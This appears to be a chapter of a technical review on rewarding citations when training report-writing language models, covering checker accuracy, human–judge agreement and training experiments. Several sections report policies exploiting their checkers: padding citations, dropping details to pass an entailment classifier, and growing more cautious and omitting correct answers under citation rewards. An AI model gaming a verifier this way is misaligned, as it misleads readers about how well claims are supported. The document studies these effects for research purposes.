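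Wan and colleagues exempt sentences of pure reasoning from needing a citation, such as a conclusion that one answer option must be wrong. This avoids penalizing an inference for lacking a direct source, but it also leaves the inference unchecked. Requiring a citation for these sentences has a drawback too, because models that added citations after writing tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary segments. On questions that required more reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's attribution F1 was 67.3 when it cited while writing and 43.7 when it added citations afterwards.

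### Finding the other sources

Guan measured how often systems find all the sources of a fact, using summaries of several news articles. Guan's system extracts individual claims from each article, merges equivalent claims from different articles, and writes the summary from the merged claims. One citation can therefore lead to several articles. In one example, three articles report that the FDA gave a recall its most serious classification, and the summary sentence cites all three.

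The test used 450 statements for which human annotators had marked support in at least two articles. Each system had to find the supporting passages. The span-first method chooses passages before it writes but does not record when two passages contain the same fact. Guan also included a control that always adds the second-best article, whether or not it supports the statement.

| System | Recall of sources (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
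|---|---|---|---|
| Merged claims | 64 | 75 | 69 |
| Same system without merging | 31 | 62 | 41 |
| Span-first method | 38 | 61 | 47 |
| Always cite two | 57 | 55 | 56 |

The system leads because of merging. Without it, recall falls below that of the span-first method. The control matters more for reward design. It cites two articles whether or not they support the statement, yet its recall is almost as high as the best system's, so a reward for recall alone would mostly reward padding. The control beats the span-first method even on F1. The sample favours the control because every statement in it has at least two sources. A training set would therefore need many statements with only one source, where the control's second citation would be wrong.

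Counting the sources that support a claim also requires a strict test of whether two passages agree. Guan notes that a program that groups claims by similarity may group "30 killed" with "47 killed". The system therefore merges two claims only if each entails the other, which raised the precision of its groupings from 71% to 90%.

Neither Guan nor Wan and colleagues trained a model on their checks. Their results show how existing outputs would score and which shortcuts would raise the score, but not whether a policy would learn those shortcuts.

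### Training on joint evidence

Two other projects did train models on checks that consider several sources together. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the model's own probabilities in place of a support checker. If $C$ is everything the model has read, $E$ the set of sentences it cites, and $r$ the statement, the reward is

$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

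The reward is high if the model would still write the statement from the cited text alone, and would be unlikely to write it without that text. This test removes all the cited texts at once, which reverses the incentive in *Think&Cite*. Suppose the model gives the statement about Lake Orrin a probability of 0.5 when it can read either the survey or the study, and 0.01 when it can read neither. If it cites only the survey, it can still read the study after the survey is removed, so the reward is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$. If it cites both, both are removed and the reward is $\log(0.5/0.01) \approx 3.9$.

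The formula has no clear penalty for adding irrelevant sentences, since they may change neither probability much. Chuang and colleagues sampled up to ten sets of citations for each statement and trained the model to prefer the set with the highest reward to its original one. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a simple version of the training, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. They then added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when these were shorter than the preferred ones, so that length no longer predicted which set was preferred. Recall then rose from 60.8% to 69.4%, and precision from 77.9% to 82.3%. But when they used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back almost to its starting point.

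Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe reinforcement learning of models for legal and other professional research at Thomson Reuters. Their factuality reward extracts individual claims from whole paragraphs and checks each claim against all the sources cited in its paragraph, so citations at the end of a paragraph cover all of it. If the sources don't support a claim, a second judge decides whether claims that have already passed imply it, separately or together. If they do, the claim gets the full score of 1.

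This second step protects comparisons. Suppose a report gives the losses for both lakes and then compares them, and the judge finds no passage that contains the comparison. Without the second step, the comparison would count as uncited and earn 0.1, lowering the average for the three claims from 1 to 0.7.

During the first stage of training for the smaller model, the share of claims with direct support rose from about 47% to 65%. Uncited claims fell from 13% to roughly 1%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the easy habit of attaching citations to uncited paragraphs. Irrelevant claims also fell, from about 19% to 14%, so the agent was not just attaching citations at random. The share of claims that passed only by implication stayed almost flat, with a slight decline. Chen and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a stricter check, so it is unknown whether one would have eliminated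 these claims. The same kind of judge produced both the percentages and the reward.

Pooling by paragraph also has a weakness, because an extra, irrelevant source does not lower the factuality score as long as the judge still finds the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues add a separate diversity score to discourage citing one source repeatedly, but it can encourage padding. A report that cites one source four times scores 1/2, and citing any second source once raises the score to 2/3.

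### Quick verification or better synthesis

The best argument for strict sentence checks is that readers can verify the result quickly. Guan had three annotators judge 255 claims from each of three systems, showing them only the cited text. The annotators took an average of 31 seconds per claim when the citation led to a passage, 14 seconds with the span-first method, and 9 seconds with merged claims. Chen and colleagues' reward allows a conclusion to depend on claims in several paragraphs, which would probably take much longer to verify.

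But these times are not evidence for limiting each sentence to one source. The fastest system cited the most separate pieces of text, 1.8 per claim compared with 1.0 for the slowest. It also cited the least text, 22 tokens per claim compared with 95. Its speed is more likely due to the short passages, which a reward can encourage without rejecting joint support.

Strictness can also make answers worse. Wan and colleagues tested methods that had Gemini 3 Flash answer in small steps and verified each step against the evidence. The combined score for citation coverage and attribution rose by an average of 9.6 points, but the accuracy of the answers fell by 7.4 points. They did no training, so a reward might have a different effect. Still, the loss is large enough that developers should measure answer accuracy alongside any strict citation score.

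Some sentences can be easy to check and still include every premise. In "Lake Orrin has lost 18% of its capacity, a larger share than Lake Venn's 11%", with each citation directly after its figure, the reader has two short passages to check and both figures needed for the comparison. The sentence would fail only under a rule that requires each source to support the whole sentence alone.

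## How accurate the automated checks are

The worked examples so far used a support checker that makes no mistakes. Real checkers make two kinds of mistake. A false pass accepts a citation that does not support its sentence, and a false alarm rejects one that does. During training, a false pass rewards the policy for a bad citation, and a false alarm withholds the reward for a good one.

### Classifiers and judge models on labelled data

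To compare checkers, researchers run them on statements that people have already marked as supported or unsupported by a document. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from 2024, combines eleven such datasets. Its leaderboard, as *GauntletScore* (2026) explains, computes balanced accuracy on each dataset and averages the eleven results. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

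If "supported" is the positive class, $TP$ is the number of supported statements that pass and $FN$ is the number that fail (false alarms). $TN$ is the number of unsupported statements that fail and $FP$ is the number that pass (false passes). Each class counts for half of the score, so a checker that passes everything scores 50%, regardless of how many statements are supported.

Balanced accuracy also indicates how well a reward can separate good citations from bad ones. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a rejection earns 0. If a good citation passes with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$, then replacing a bad citation with a good one raises the expected reward by

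$$a - b = 2\,\text{BAcc} - 1.$$

The gap between the average rewards for good and bad citations is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses at random. *HalluGuard* reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, which makes the gap 0.55. The model scored 90.0% on the REVEAL dataset but only 60.2% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. On text like ExpertQA's, a good citation would earn only 0.2 more than a bad one on average.

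Small trained checkers have kept fairly close to large judge models. According to *GauntletScore*, a small model called MiniCheck, trained on synthetic data, matched GPT-4 on this task in 2024. GPT-4 is long out of date, but in a more recent comparison, a checker scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than a frontier judge, at about 1/64 of the price. Those 2.9 points reduce the gap by about 0.06.

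The price difference matters because training requires so many verdicts. A report with 40 cited claims takes 80 calls under Shao and colleagues' formula. With inputs of equal length, 80 calls to the cheaper checker would cost about as much as 1.25 calls to the frontier judge. Human checkers cost far more than either. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) paid graduate students $35 an hour for a more involved checking task, which took about ten minutes and cost nearly $6 per sentence.

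*GauntletScore* describes Jev-as-a-Judge, a system in which a first model decides the claims it is confident about and sends the rest to a frontier model. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the two models were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors. Combining the models changed the cost more than the accuracy, and the savings came from how few claims reached the frontier model, not from the confidence signal. The different errors are useful to developers because a second checker can expose mistakes that the first one shares with the policy.

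Checkers also differ in how much text they can read. For a small classifier, developers usually have to cut a long page into pieces and keep the best verdict from any piece. This works when one paragraph contains the whole fact. But if the survey of Lake Orrin gives the 1990 capacity in its introduction and the 2020 capacity in its conclusion, no single piece supports the 18% loss. A judge model can read the whole survey, but the extra text may make it less accurate. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, noticed informally that GPT-4o judged better when it saw one cited passage at a time than when it saw several together. Joining all the cited passages before checking them may therefore make a reward less accurate.

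A judge model that returns a score instead of a yes or no also needs a pass threshold. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs for relevance and 624 for factual support, and counts any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. No judge was best at both tasks. The benchmark also measures pass-rate drift, which is the judge's pass rate minus the pass rate in the human labels, so a positive drift means the judge is lenient.

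All these figures come from text that was not optimized against the checker. They may not hold after training, when a policy has learned to produce what the checker accepts, such as sentences copied from the source.

### The right topic on the wrong page

A benchmark average depends on how obvious the unsupported statements are. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, varied this using about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs. The easy version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. The medium version, available only for court opinions, replaced it with another case cited in the same document. The hard version kept the case and changed only the page number. The model then received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, and judged whether the page supported the claim.

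Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74–93% of the medium substitutions, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

One sentence quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it by paraphrasing words that were not on the page. For about two thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed explicit wording that did not exist. It was confusing relevance with support, the error a support checker is meant to detect. Where the sentence contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of the misses, so an ordinary text search could have flagged those citations.

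The table gives results for five of the configurations on court opinions. The gap ($a - b$ above) is the share of wrong pages caught minus the share of valid citations flagged, in percentage points. The stricter prompt told the model to look for quoted words, judge the page rather than the case, and not claim wording it could not find.

| Model | Wrong pages caught (%) | Valid citations flagged (%) | Gap | Gap with stricter prompt |
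|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 32.4 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 47.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 46.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 45.3 | 54.0 |

Of the fourteen models, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, but it also flagged a third of the valid citations, so as a reward it would separate good citations from bad ones less well than the others here. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a valid citation but missed most of the wrong pages.

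Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more skeptical but not more selective. That seems too pessimistic for court opinions, where the gap between the share of wrong pages caught and the false alarm rate widened for 13 of the 14 configurations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of wrong pages caught rose by 15 points and the false alarm rate by only one. The comparison is approximate because the false alarm rate covers all valid citations, including those without a page number. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may do better.

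### Agreement corrected for chance

Verma knew which citations were wrong because the study had altered them. With ordinary answers, nobody knows in advance which citations are wrong, so people have to re-check the automated verdicts by hand. Assessors did this on a large scale for the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups submitted systems that answer questions with cited passages. Thakur and colleagues compared human assessors with GPT-4o on 45 submissions and 36 topics. For each sentence, the assessor and the model read only the first cited passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and judged whether it gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

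On 22 of the topics, the assessors labeled 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs.

Some of those matches would have happened by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of pairs on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if they chose labels independently, each at their usual rates. Then

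$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The assessors labelled 41% of the pairs as full support, 25% as partial support and 35% as no support, while GPT-4o's shares were 46%, 36% and 18%. Chance agreement is therefore $0.41 \times 0.46 + 0.25 \times 0.36 + 0.35 \times 0.18 \approx 0.34$. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the pairs, so kappa is $(0.56 - 0.34)/(1 - 0.34) \approx 0.33$, or about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

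Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly every item has the same label. Verma had three legal analysts label ten citations from briefs. All three agreed on 80% of them, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was −0.07. That value would result if 28 of the 30 votes were for the same label and the two dissenting votes were on different citations. Chance alone would then produce 88% agreement between pairs of analysts, slightly more than the 87% they achieved. Verma also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and came to 0.85. With only ten citations, neither statistic is very informative.

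### Partial support

The table shows how often each combination of labels occurred in the from-scratch condition, as a percentage of all pairs. Its figures are reconstructed from the totals and percentages that Thakur and colleagues published.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

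GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed on 44% of the pairs. In five sixths of those cases, one of them had chosen partial support. In the rest, which made up 7.4% of all pairs, one had chosen full support and the other none. The most common disagreement was GPT-4o choosing partial support where the assessor chose none. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose partial support when the passage shared only the sentence's theme. It also confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, which made it more likely to choose full support.

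A yes-or-no question avoids part of the problem, but the result depends on whether partial support counts as a pass. If only full support counts, the assessors and GPT-4o agree on 74% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.47 and a pass-rate drift of 5 points. If partial support also counts, agreement is similar (75%), but kappa falls to 0.37 and the drift rises to 17 points. GPT-4o was therefore more reliable at judging whether a passage supports the whole sentence than whether it supports any of it.

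Many scoring systems use the second question, at least for precision. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts a citation as precise if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence. For claim coverage, it requires support for every claim but also accepts sources cited in the sentence before or after. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that accepts partial support for precision but requires full support for recall. Under the formula of Shao and colleagues, partial support scores 0.67 and no support scores 0. A judge that behaved like GPT-4o would therefore give two thirds of the full mark to 15% of the pairs, all of which the assessors had rejected.

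Errors of this kind tend to average out over many answers. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the submissions by average score, the human and automatic rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, so they put about nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. The scores scattered widely on individual topics. GRPO compares a handful of rollouts for the same question, which is more like scoring individual topics than ranking systems by their averages, so a judge that ranks systems well may still rank rollouts badly.

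### When people see the machine's label

For the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label beside each pair and could change it. Exact agreement rose to 72%, and kappa, calculated from the published totals, was about 0.57.

Much of this rise may come from anchoring. An assessor who is unsure between partial and no support will often accept the label already on the screen, which then counts as agreement. The disagreements fit this explanation, since assessors still overruled the model when it looked plainly wrong but mostly accepted its label in borderline cases. Disputes over partial support became less common, while the share of pairs that GPT-4o marked as full support and the assessor as none hardly changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%.

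The two conditions used different topics, and the second set may have been easier, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. A label can also help assessors legitimately, since one who has missed a fact in the middle of a passage may look again after seeing "full support".

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors across both conditions, and had another person judge them from scratch to find out who was right. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. Where the assessors had edited GPT-4o's labels, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o in 52% and with the assessor in 37%. If the assessors had changed labels only where GPT-4o was wrong, the new judge should have agreed with them most of the time.

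Several details weaken this result as evidence for GPT-4o. In about 18% of the from-scratch disagreements, the independent judge chose a label that neither GPT-4o nor the original assessors had chosen. The original assessors labelled 47% of the sample as no support, GPT-4o labelled about half as partial, and the independent judge labelled half as full. Llama 3.1 405B, which judged the same sample with the same prompt, agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the independent judge did (a kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29 in the from-scratch condition). Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Nobody re-checked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had agreed, so any errors they shared were not counted.

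In a smaller experiment by Hwang and colleagues, which concerned relevance rather than support, experts marked irrelevant passages in research reports. They then reviewed 151 disagreements with a judge model, seeing its reasoning where available, and kept their own answer in only 15–17% of cases. In the rest, they either adopted the model's answer or called the difference subjective. They adopted the model's answer more often on questions near their field than on questions they had written about their own research.

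### Re-checking research reports

TREC's passages were short, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Other studies tested newer judges on long reports, with far fewer judgments.

Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers in AI and language processing to check 80 claims from generated reports against excerpts from the cited sources. The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. With 80 claims, the 69% figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

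In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge passed a claim that the researcher did not. These cases make up about a quarter of all the claims. Overrating every citation equally would do little harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Passing pages that are merely on the right topic is more damaging, because the policy then gets no extra reward for searching further to find a page that contains the fact.

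The researchers often found the claims from one product, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit's claims, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% per citation, so some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. But an agent in training also writes unclear sentences, so the lower figures, which include Elicit, may better predict how a reward would perform.

Agreement was much higher in *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports. The automated labels and those of a legal expert had an average kappa of 0.82 over 837 judgments. Of these, 364 concern whether a cited law or case exists, which is largely a matter of looking it up in a database. The other 473 concern whether the report describes the source faithfully and whether the source supports the claim, and their kappas were just as high, between 0.80 and 0.92.

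The expert who labeled the test examples had earlier led the refinement of the instructions on a separate set of examples. The result therefore shows that a judge model can learn one expert's conventions, but it is weaker evidence that another lawyer would accept the model's verdicts. The benchmark has separate labels for a source that partially supports a claim and for a claim that goes further than its source, but both earn 0.5. When Li and colleagues compared these scores instead of the labels, kappa for whether statutes supported the claims rose from 0.80 to 0.95. Much of the disagreement was between labels that earn the same score, so it would not affect a reward.

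Hirsch and colleagues gave their checker the harder task of tracing an unsupported sentence back to the sub-agent that introduced the problem, in systems that divide the work among sub-agents. At each stage, GPT-5 mini extracts the passages in the sub-agent's input that support the sentence, identifies which citations belong to them, and tests whether the cited passages are sufficient. The method then assigns one of several labels, such as invented content, a missing citation or an incomplete set of citations.

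Two people labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled their disagreements. The method matched the settled labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Its choice of supporting passages, which determines where the trace goes next, agreed with the annotators on 75% of the relevant sentences. If each verdict is right 76% of the time and the errors are independent, a trace through two sub-agents will be right at both stages only about 58% of the time. The study attributes 84.7% of the errors in reports by one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, to its lead agent, but that figure is subject to the same uncertainty.

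### Choosing the better report

Some benchmarks report much higher agreement because their human judges answered a different question. For *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025), seven of the paper's authors compared pairs of reports on 210 questions and chose the better one for informativeness, coherence and accuracy, with no ties allowed. The judge model's scores for citation precision agreed with these choices at a kappa of 0.86.

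Nobody in that comparison checked whether a particular source supported a particular sentence. The kappa for citation recall was also 0.86, although the benchmark defines recall as the share of claims with any citation, whether or not it supports the claim. Clarity, which has nothing to do with sources, had a kappa of 0.89. Good systems tend to write clearly, cite often and cite accurately, so the report that people prefer will score higher on almost any measure of quality. The systems in the benchmark also differed widely in citation precision, from zero for those that cited nothing to 89%.

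Hwang and colleagues found that the judge's agreement with experts depended on which systems they compared. Its overall score agreed with the experts' preferences 71.4% of the time for three systems of clearly different quality, but only 44.6% of the time for three of the best systems. The judge and its instructions were the same in both cases.

Across all six systems, the judge's scores for citation precision and recall predicted which report experts preferred only about 42% of the time, with a tie as a possible outcome. The judge may still have read the sources correctly, since experts may prefer a report with weaker citations if it answers the question better, and they agreed with one another only 55% of the time. Four other judge models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced similar overall results, so a stronger judge would probably not have helped. Testing how well a model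 checks whether sources support claims requires people to judge the same claims against the same sources, using the same definition of support.

### Human error and the ceiling

Every agreement figure above uses human judgments as the standard, but people misread sources too. One TREC assessor chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both ages. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. Assessors also occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when nothing in the passage supported it, perhaps because they already knew it was true.

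Such errors limit the agreement that even a perfect checker can reach. If two people are each right on 89% of yes-or-no judgments and their errors are independent, they will agree on $0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 80\%$ of the items. An equally accurate checker will also agree with either of them 80% of the time, and a checker that is never wrong will agree 89% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a benchmark for human-level accuracy, and a more accurate checker can exceed it.

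Two of the studies measured agreement between people on the same task, which allows a direct comparison of kappas.

| Task | Two people | Checker and people | Checker, run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of citation error, Hirsch and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.62 | not measured |
| Faithful description of a statute, Li and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Statute supports the claim, Li and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

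In the first row, the checker agrees with people somewhat less often than they agree with each other, even though it had the advantage of being compared with labels that a third person had settled. In the second row, it agrees with the main expert more closely than another expert did. It may be more accurate than the second expert, but it may also have picked up the main expert's habits, since that expert helped write its instructions. The last column shows that the judge also changed about one label in ten when it judged the same statutes again, so identical citations can earn different rewards.

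Wrong labels in the test data do not explain every failure. Verma's legal analysts agreed with the intended labels for 88% of the citations from court opinions, so some of the altered page numbers may by chance lead to pages that support the claim. If that were true of 12% of them, a perfect checker would catch 88% of the altered citations, whereas the best model caught 61% with the basic prompt.

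## Training with an entailment classifier as the reward

Researchers were using entailment scores as rewards for summarization models by 2018, and by 2024 they had extended the idea to cited answers. The models in those experiments are now several generations old, and developers of report-writing agents have largely switched to judge models. The experiments are still useful because they tested how much completeness a model loses when it is rewarded for supported claims.

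### Summaries with fewer details

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) trained models to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. An entailment classifier took the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to entailment. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original summarizer.

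The summaries contained no citations, but the reward creates the same incentive as it would for cited sentences, which is to leave out details that could be wrong. With a weak KL penalty, the share of summaries that passed the classifier rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and the average summary length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. The smallest model (220 million parameters) ended up writing summaries about half as long as the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, it replaced "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

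Human raters nevertheless preferred the new summaries. On a sample of 100 articles, the share of summaries they judged fully attributable rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, and the share they judged to contain the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%. A one-sentence news summary can omit a place name and still report the main event, but losing such details would do more harm to a research report that had to give dates and amounts.

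The classifier was far more lenient than the raters, but the gap was almost as large before training, so the raters confirmed nearly all of the gain (29 points, compared with 31 by the classifier). Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles that were not in the article. The classifier accepted most of these, so removing them would rarely have raised the reward.

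### Three rewards for a cited answer

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to citations, starting from LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model rarely cited anything, even when the prompt contained examples, so they first fine-tuned it on answers written by ChatGPT. They then trained it on about 3,000 questions from three ALCE datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (mostly "how" and "why" questions). Each question came with five retrieved passages.

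The model received its two citation rewards at the relevant sentence or bracket. It received its correctness reward, which measured coverage of the expected information, at the last token of the answer. In a comparison version, it received the sum of all three rewards only at the end.

Huang and colleagues tried both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. In their form of rejection sampling, the model wrote two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers, and the program kept the eight extended answers with the highest total reward. This repeated until the answers were finished, and the best one became a training example. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization, a predecessor of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average.

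The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: correctness | ELI5: citation recall | ELI5: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted with examples | 34.2 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| After imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
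| Then rejection sampling | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Then both | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| ChatGPT | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised citation recall on ASQA from 14% to 75%. Training with the rewards then added 3 percentage points of recall and 8 of precision, and considerably more on ELI5. On QAMPARI, citation recall and precision never rose much above 20%. It also helped to give each reward at the part of the response it applied to. With a single reward at the end of the response, the combined methods reached a precision of only 69.4% on ASQA and 50.6% on ELI5.

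Huang and colleagues concluded that rejection sampling was more effective than reinforcement learning, but the comparison is uneven. Rejection sampling chose its training examples with TRUE, the 11-billion-parameter classifier that also computed the final scores, while reinforcement learning used a smaller classifier. Some of the advantage of rejection sampling may therefore come from learning what TRUE accepts. Adding reinforcement learning after rejection sampling raised precision by 2 points on ASQA and 5 on ELI5. This gain is more convincing because a different classifier provided the reward, though both classifiers belong to the T5 family and may share some errors.

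They also tested the model on ExpertQA, which it had not seen in training. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while the total number of sentences fell from 7,293 to 6,256. The number of supported sentences still grew by about 10%, so the model had not raised its score merely by writing less. Its factual precision, measured by a separate automatic check, hardly changed (83.5% before training and 83.8% after).

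### Correctness against citations

To separate the effects of the rewards, Huang and colleagues repeated the rejection sampling with subsets of them and trained a new model on each resulting dataset.

| Dataset and reward | Correctness (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, all three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 51 |
| ASQA, correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 56 |
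| ASQA, citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 56 |
| QAMPARI, all three | 17.5 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 11 |
| QAMPARI, correctness only | 23.1 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15 |
| QAMPARI, citations only | 12.6 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 11 |
| ELI5, all three | 11.9 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 83 |
| ELI5, correctness only | 13.6 | 41.1 | 43.4 | 88 |
| ELI5, citations only | 11.2 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 84 |

When correctness was the only reward, answers became longer, because an extra guess might match an expected item and wrong guesses weren't penalized. Citation quality fell quickly. On ASQA, citation recall ended up 20 points lower than before the rejection sampling, so the model had lost some of the citing behavior it had learned from ChatGPT.

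With the citation rewards alone, citations improved slightly on the two datasets with long answers, but correctness fell on all three datasets. The drop on ASQA was tiny, and correctness there was still 5 points higher than before the rejection sampling, while on QAMPARI it was 5 points lower than before the sampling. Including a correct list item without a supporting passage lowers the citation reward, but omitting the item does not. Answer length would not have revealed the drop in correctness, since these answers were about as long as those from the model trained on all three rewards.

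The severity of the conflict depends on how much of the expected answer the passages contain. On ASQA, the five passages contained 57.7% of the expected answers. On ELI5, they contained only 9.1% of the expected points, while ChatGPT's answers covered 13.5%, so some of the points it covered must have come from its memory. A model trained to cite would do better to leave such points out, even though they are correct. A research agent could look for another source, but this model could not search.

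### Choosing sentences with a running score

*Think&Cite* used the same signal without training. Before each sentence, Li and Ng had GPT-4o write a query, read three passages and, if they were unhelpful, revise the query. They used Monte Carlo tree search to explore alternative sentences as branches of a tree, scoring each partial answer by its citation F1 plus a separate score for text quality.

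Each new score also updates the average $V$ of every shorter partial answer on the same branch. To decide where to continue, the program picks the partial answer $s$ with the highest value of

$$V(s) + 0.2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ and $N(p)$ the number of visits to the partial answer $p$ that it extends. The square root favours options that the program has rarely tried. Suppose $p$ has had ten visits. A continuation with an average of 0.9 after six visits gets 1.02, and one with an average of 0.7 after a single visit gets 1.00. The program returns to the better one, but if the averages stay the same, it will try the weaker one two visits later.

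On ASQA, this produced a citation recall of 89.5%, a precision of 87.1% and a correctness of 50.1%, compared with 81.3%, 80.4% and 46.7% without the citation F1 in the score. The citation signal improved correctness too, probably because the program could replace an unsupported sentence with one based on new passages. TRUE both guided the search and scored the result, so some of the citation gain may come from sentences that TRUE wrongly classifies as supported. The correctness score is a simple text match, so it does not have this weakness.

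The running F1 suits short answers. If every sentence has one citation, an unsupported second sentence lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and an unsupported sixth sentence, the maximum here, lowers it to 0.83. In a report with 100 sentences, an unsupported final sentence would lower the score by only 0.01, which would do little to steer the search away from it.

*Self-Correcting RAG*, a tree-search system from 2026, uses the classifier's probabilities directly and heavily penalizes contradictions. It scores each sentence against the single snippet that best supports it, so a sentence that needs two snippets may get a low score.

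### Newer models and a separate classifier

The conflict between correctness and citations persisted in newer models. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward of 0.5 for a statement that contains an expected answer. The model gains another 0.5 if an entailment check confirms the citations and loses 0.5 if it does not. A correct statement whose citations fail the check therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong statement.

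They applied this reward to eight models already trained on GPT-4's answers. These are the average changes, calculated from their published results.

| Dataset | Answer correctness (points) | Citation quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | −8.3 | +5.1 |
| QAMPARI | −10.7 | −7.7 |
| ELI5 | +0.5 | +9.8 |

Sim and colleagues suggest that the models became cautious, giving one or two safe answers when the documents contained more. The training rewarded refusals when the documents lacked an answer, which may have encouraged this caution. Sim and colleagues also say that exact text matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting.

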